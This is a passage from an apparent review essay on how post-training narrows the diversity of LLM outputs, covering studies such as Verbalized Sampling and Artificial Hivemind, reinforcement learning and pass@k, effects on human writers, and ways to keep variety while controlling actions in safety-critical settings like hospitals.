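| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Larger models in a family usually gave fewer different answers. The tiny Llama model's answers varied the most, but many were poor, so its combined score was low. The eight researchers also each wrote one answer to 100 of the prompts, and their answers varied more than those of most of the models. All these models are now old.

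Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer an explanation. Developers train a model on people's choices between pairs of replies, and people tend to prefer familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had marked as equally correct, the more typical reply tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. If several answers are equally good, training on such ratings changes their probabilities to

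new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

where α is the strength of the preference for familiar text and β is how firmly training holds the model to its earlier probabilities.

Suppose three equally good opening lines have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and γ is 3. Training changes them to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, as would lowering the temperature from 1 to 1/3. In this idealised case, a temperature of 3 would restore the old probabilities. In a real model, raising the temperature is a poor way to undo the narrowing because it affects every token, whether or not the alternatives are equally good, and so makes wrong and meaningless tokens far more likely too.

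The same researchers had one 70-billion-parameter model continue poems at each stage of its training. Diversity, measured as one minus the average similarity, was 45.4% in the base model. It fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and to 10.8% after training on preferences. Most of the loss came before preference training, the stage their theory concerns, so a taste for familiar text can't fully explain it.

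Other studies disagree about which training stage reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. After training, between 40% and 79% of the questions in one test produced answers that all meant the same thing. The same paper also reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a man named Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), two versions of the same model lost variety at different stages. The version trained for long reasoning kept 36% of the base model's diversity on school mathematics after fine-tuning, while the version trained to follow instructions lost most of its variety in preference training.

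That loss may not matter for school mathematics, where the reasoning version got 92% of the problems right and one route to a correct answer is enough. Output can also vary more than a task calls for, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) treats both too much spread and too little as faults.

### Do all models think alike?

Switching between models won't restore the variety that each has lost if they all give the same answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, at a temperature of 1. For 79% of the model-request pairs in their main results, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. When the researchers raised the temperature to 2 and used min-p, a method that drops tokens much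 less likely than the most likely one, the share of pairs above 0.8 fell only to 61%.

Jiang and colleagues compared those figures with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues reported exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the original comparison suggested.

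Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the best-known example, the claim that 25 models' metaphors for time form two groups, rivers and weavers. In their sample from 15 newer models, 80.5% of answers used a river, and the rest used many rarer images. Of the answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. These results weaken the claim of two groups but hardly show that the models are varied. Within-model similarity in the newer sample averaged 0.805, about what Jiang and colleagues had found.

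Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models may be reflecting what people write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected that LLMs had written most of them. In their current text, Jiang and colleagues are more cautious than in the passages their critics quote, and they present changes to training as one part of a broader solution.

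### Asking for variety

Users can recover some variety by changing the request, which matters now that many new models no longer accept a temperature setting. Verbalized sampling, the method the 2025 paper is named after, asks the model for several answers and a probability for each. On the poems, it kept diversity at about 30% after preference training, compared with 10.8% for a direct request. Human judges rated pairs of jokes at 1.83 for direct requests and 3.01 for verbalized sampling, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

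Asking for five jokes without probabilities scored 2.93, so nearly all of that gain came from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities helped more with poems and stories. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for all possible answers. On simple questions with many right answers, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87% when the request also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with the probabilities.

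*NoveltyBench* asked three models for another answer with their earlier answers still in view, and all three then roughly matched the variety of the eight human writers. Telling a model to be original worked much less well. Schaeffer and colleagues found something similar with a prompt that cast the model as a poet known for startling images. The answers became considerably more varied by the embedding measures, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance.

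For safety-critical uses, the success of lists matters more than the differences between prompts, because a list provides variety within a single output. A deterministic system can return the same list of ten different suggestions every time, so a hospital that needs repeatable behaviour can still ask for a range of options.

### One try against many

Reinforcement learning allows the most direct measurement of what a model gains and loses when training concentrates its answers. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and developers reward the correct attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared how models did on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after such training. The trained models did better on a single try, but the base models solved more of the problems at least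 once when given dozens or hundreds of tries. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made the models choose good solutions more often but did not teach them new ones.

An imaginary example shows how the two results can both be true. Before training, a model solves 80 of 100 problems, each on 30% of runs, and never solves the other 20. After training, it solves 50 of the 100, each on 90% of runs, and never solves the other 50.

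| Tries per problem | Solved at least once, before training | Solved at least once, after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 45 |
| 2 | 41 | 50 |
| 3 | 53 | 50 |
| 10 | 78 | 50 |

One objection is that a model given many tries can succeed by luck. The answers in one popular mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of guessing correctly within 1,024 tries. Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted a try only if its reasoning was also correct, and found that the trained models then kept their lead. The objection is weaker for programming, where a random guess almost never passes the tests.

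Another objection is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a small model for much longer and on more kinds of problem, and it solved some problems that its base model never solved in any number of tries. On some mathematics tests, however, they also found no gain, or a loss, when the models were given many tries. So the loss that Yue and colleagues measured does occur in some settings, but reinforcement learning does not always cause it.

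Developers have their own reasons to preserve variety in a model's outputs. *PRISM* (2026) explains that once a model's attempts all become versions of one solution, rewards carry little new information and learning stalls. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) notes that repeated sampling helps with proofs only if the samples follow different lines of reasoning.

Which model is better depends on who checks the answers. The trained model in the table is better for a pharmacist who gets one reply, because it is right nearly twice as often, while the untrained model is better for a mathematician who can check every attempt in Lean.

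### People who write with AI

Models also affect the variety of what people produce. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), about 300 people wrote very short stories. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and some could ask for up to five. Other people judged the stories written with up to five ideas to be about 8% more novel than the unaided ones, and the least creative writers gained the most. But the stories written with AI ideas were more like each other than the unaided ones were.

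Later studies agree only in part. In a study of 36 people by Anderson and colleagues (2024), ideas produced with ChatGPT were more alike across users than ideas produced with a deck of creative prompts. Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) showed more than 800 people a mixture of human and AI ideas before asking for their own. Seeing many AI examples made the group's ideas more varied but no more creative. How people encountered the AI's ideas probably explains part of the difference between the studies, since adding AI examples to a pool of human ones is not the same as giving everyone the same assistant.

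The model's training also affects how varied people's writing is. Padmakumar and He (2024) had people write essays alone, with a base model, or with a version trained on human feedback. Only the version trained on feedback made the essays more alike. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) summarises the wider research similarly, reporting better problem solving but less variety across many outputs. None of these experiments measured what would happen if everyone used the same model at temperature zero, though its suggestions to different people could only become more alike.

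### Diagnoses, hazards and test scenarios

Some safety work depends on considering a variety of possibilities. A doctor who never thinks of a rare disease can't test for it, and an engineer can't guard against a hazard that nobody has listed.

The story experiments suggest a danger for teams. Suppose a machine has 20 hazards and each of eight engineers, working alone, finds five at random. Together they will find about 18. If all eight first consult the same LLM, which gives everyone the same six hazards, and each then adds one more, each engineer lists seven hazards instead of five, but the team finds only about 12. If the engineers write their own lists before they see the LLM's, the team finds between 18 and 19. This only requires changing the order of work, and it recovers more hazards than any temperature setting could.

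Repeated sampling is an unreliable way to find rare possibilities. If an LLM mentions a rare disease in 2% of its short replies, there is a 45% chance that at least one of 30 replies will mention it. If training has cut that 2% to 0.2%, the chance is 6%. Asking for a long list is usually better, but the list will still have gaps. In the test with simple questions, GPT-4o's coverage rose only from 93% to 94% when the number of answers rose from 100 to 1,000. Diagnosing a patient is harder than answering these questions. A longer list will also contain more diseases the patient doesn't have, each of which may lead to a needless scan.

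Systematic search can provide variety without randomness. Suppose a team testing a car's emergency brake wants to cover six kinds of weather, ten kinds of obstacle and five kinds of road, which makes 300 combinations. A simple program can list all 300, and an LLM can then fill in the details of each. If the LLM instead picked 300 times at random, with every combination equally likely, it would cover only about 190. It would cover far fewer if it returned to one scene as often as the models returned to the river. However, the program can't include a type of obstacle that nobody gave it, and varied suggestions from people and models are most useful for finding these missing types.

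Some evidence suggests that varied test material has practical value. In *Verbalized Sampling*, two LLMs each wrote 1,000 mathematics questions, which were then used to train small models. Before this training, the small models averaged 32.8% on three tests. Training on questions from direct requests lowered the average to 30.6%, while training on questions from verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1%. Because the experiment concerned training rather than finding faults, it supports the point about test scenarios only by analogy.

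### Vary the options, fix the action

Designers can keep both variety and control by dividing the task, letting outputs vary while a system generates options and restricting that variation once someone has chosen. *NoveltyBench* expresses hope for future models that can move between diversity and consistency as the task requires, but dividing the task can already achieve much of this effect.

Suppose a patient with kidney disease develops an infection after a hip operation. An LLM with sampling switched on proposes 12 treatment plans. Software merges the duplicates and removes any plan that includes a drug the patient is allergic to. A doctor chooses one of the remaining plans. A conventional program then calculates the dose and sends the order exactly as the doctor approved it, without passing it through an LLM.

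If the best plan appears in 30% of samples, 12 samples have a 98.6% chance of including it. If the doctor recognises it nine times in ten, the patient gets it about 89% of the time. Under greedy decoding the doctor would see only one plan, and the best one would never appear if the model gave another a slightly higher probability. The calculation assumes that the samples are independent and that the doctor can tell a good plan from a bad one. A doctor who always took the first plan on the list would gain nothing from the other 11.

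More options also bring more chances of harm. If 2% of plans are dangerous and the software misses 5% of those, the chance that a single plan is dangerous and still reaches the doctor is 0.1%. With 12 plans, the chance that at least one dangerous plan reaches the doctor rises to 1.2%, and the doctor must then reject it, perhaps at the end of a long shift.

Doctors treating two patients with identical records may also see different options. A plan that appears in 3% of samples has a 31% chance of appearing at least once in 12 samples, so there is a 43% chance that one doctor sees it and the other doesn't. Fixed seeds and repeatable arithmetic would give identical records identical lists. Asking once for a list with greedy decoding would do the same with less computation.

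The division works badly if generating options already has consequences. An agent that orders blood tests to help it think of diagnoses is acting on the patient, so those orders need the same limits as a treatment. In an emergency, staff may not have time to compare 12 plans, so a hospital should generate and compare them beforehand, when it writes its emergency protocol.

### Where originality has no place

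Many safety-critical functions, like the reactor protection systems described earlier, don't need new ideas. If a pump has to deliver a prescribed dose, for example, delivering a different one would be a fault. Losing creativity is therefore no reason not to restrict randomness in such functions.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that taking the same steps on every run may be undesirable in open-ended creative work, and they let practitioners leave this measure out of the consistency score there. The exception covers only how the agent reaches a result. An agent that looks for hazards could reasonably search in a different order each time, but one that gives a blood transfusion should always check the patient's blood group first.

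Some decisions fall between these extremes and have several acceptable answers. *NoveltyBench* calls consistency crucial in healthcare, but warns that a consistent model can impose a single view on its users. Of two patients with the same worn knee, one may reasonably choose surgery and the other exercise. A system that always recommends surgery hides that choice, and one that recommends surgery to a random 60% of patients makes it for them. A fully deterministic system can leave the choice to patients by giving them all the same account of both treatments.
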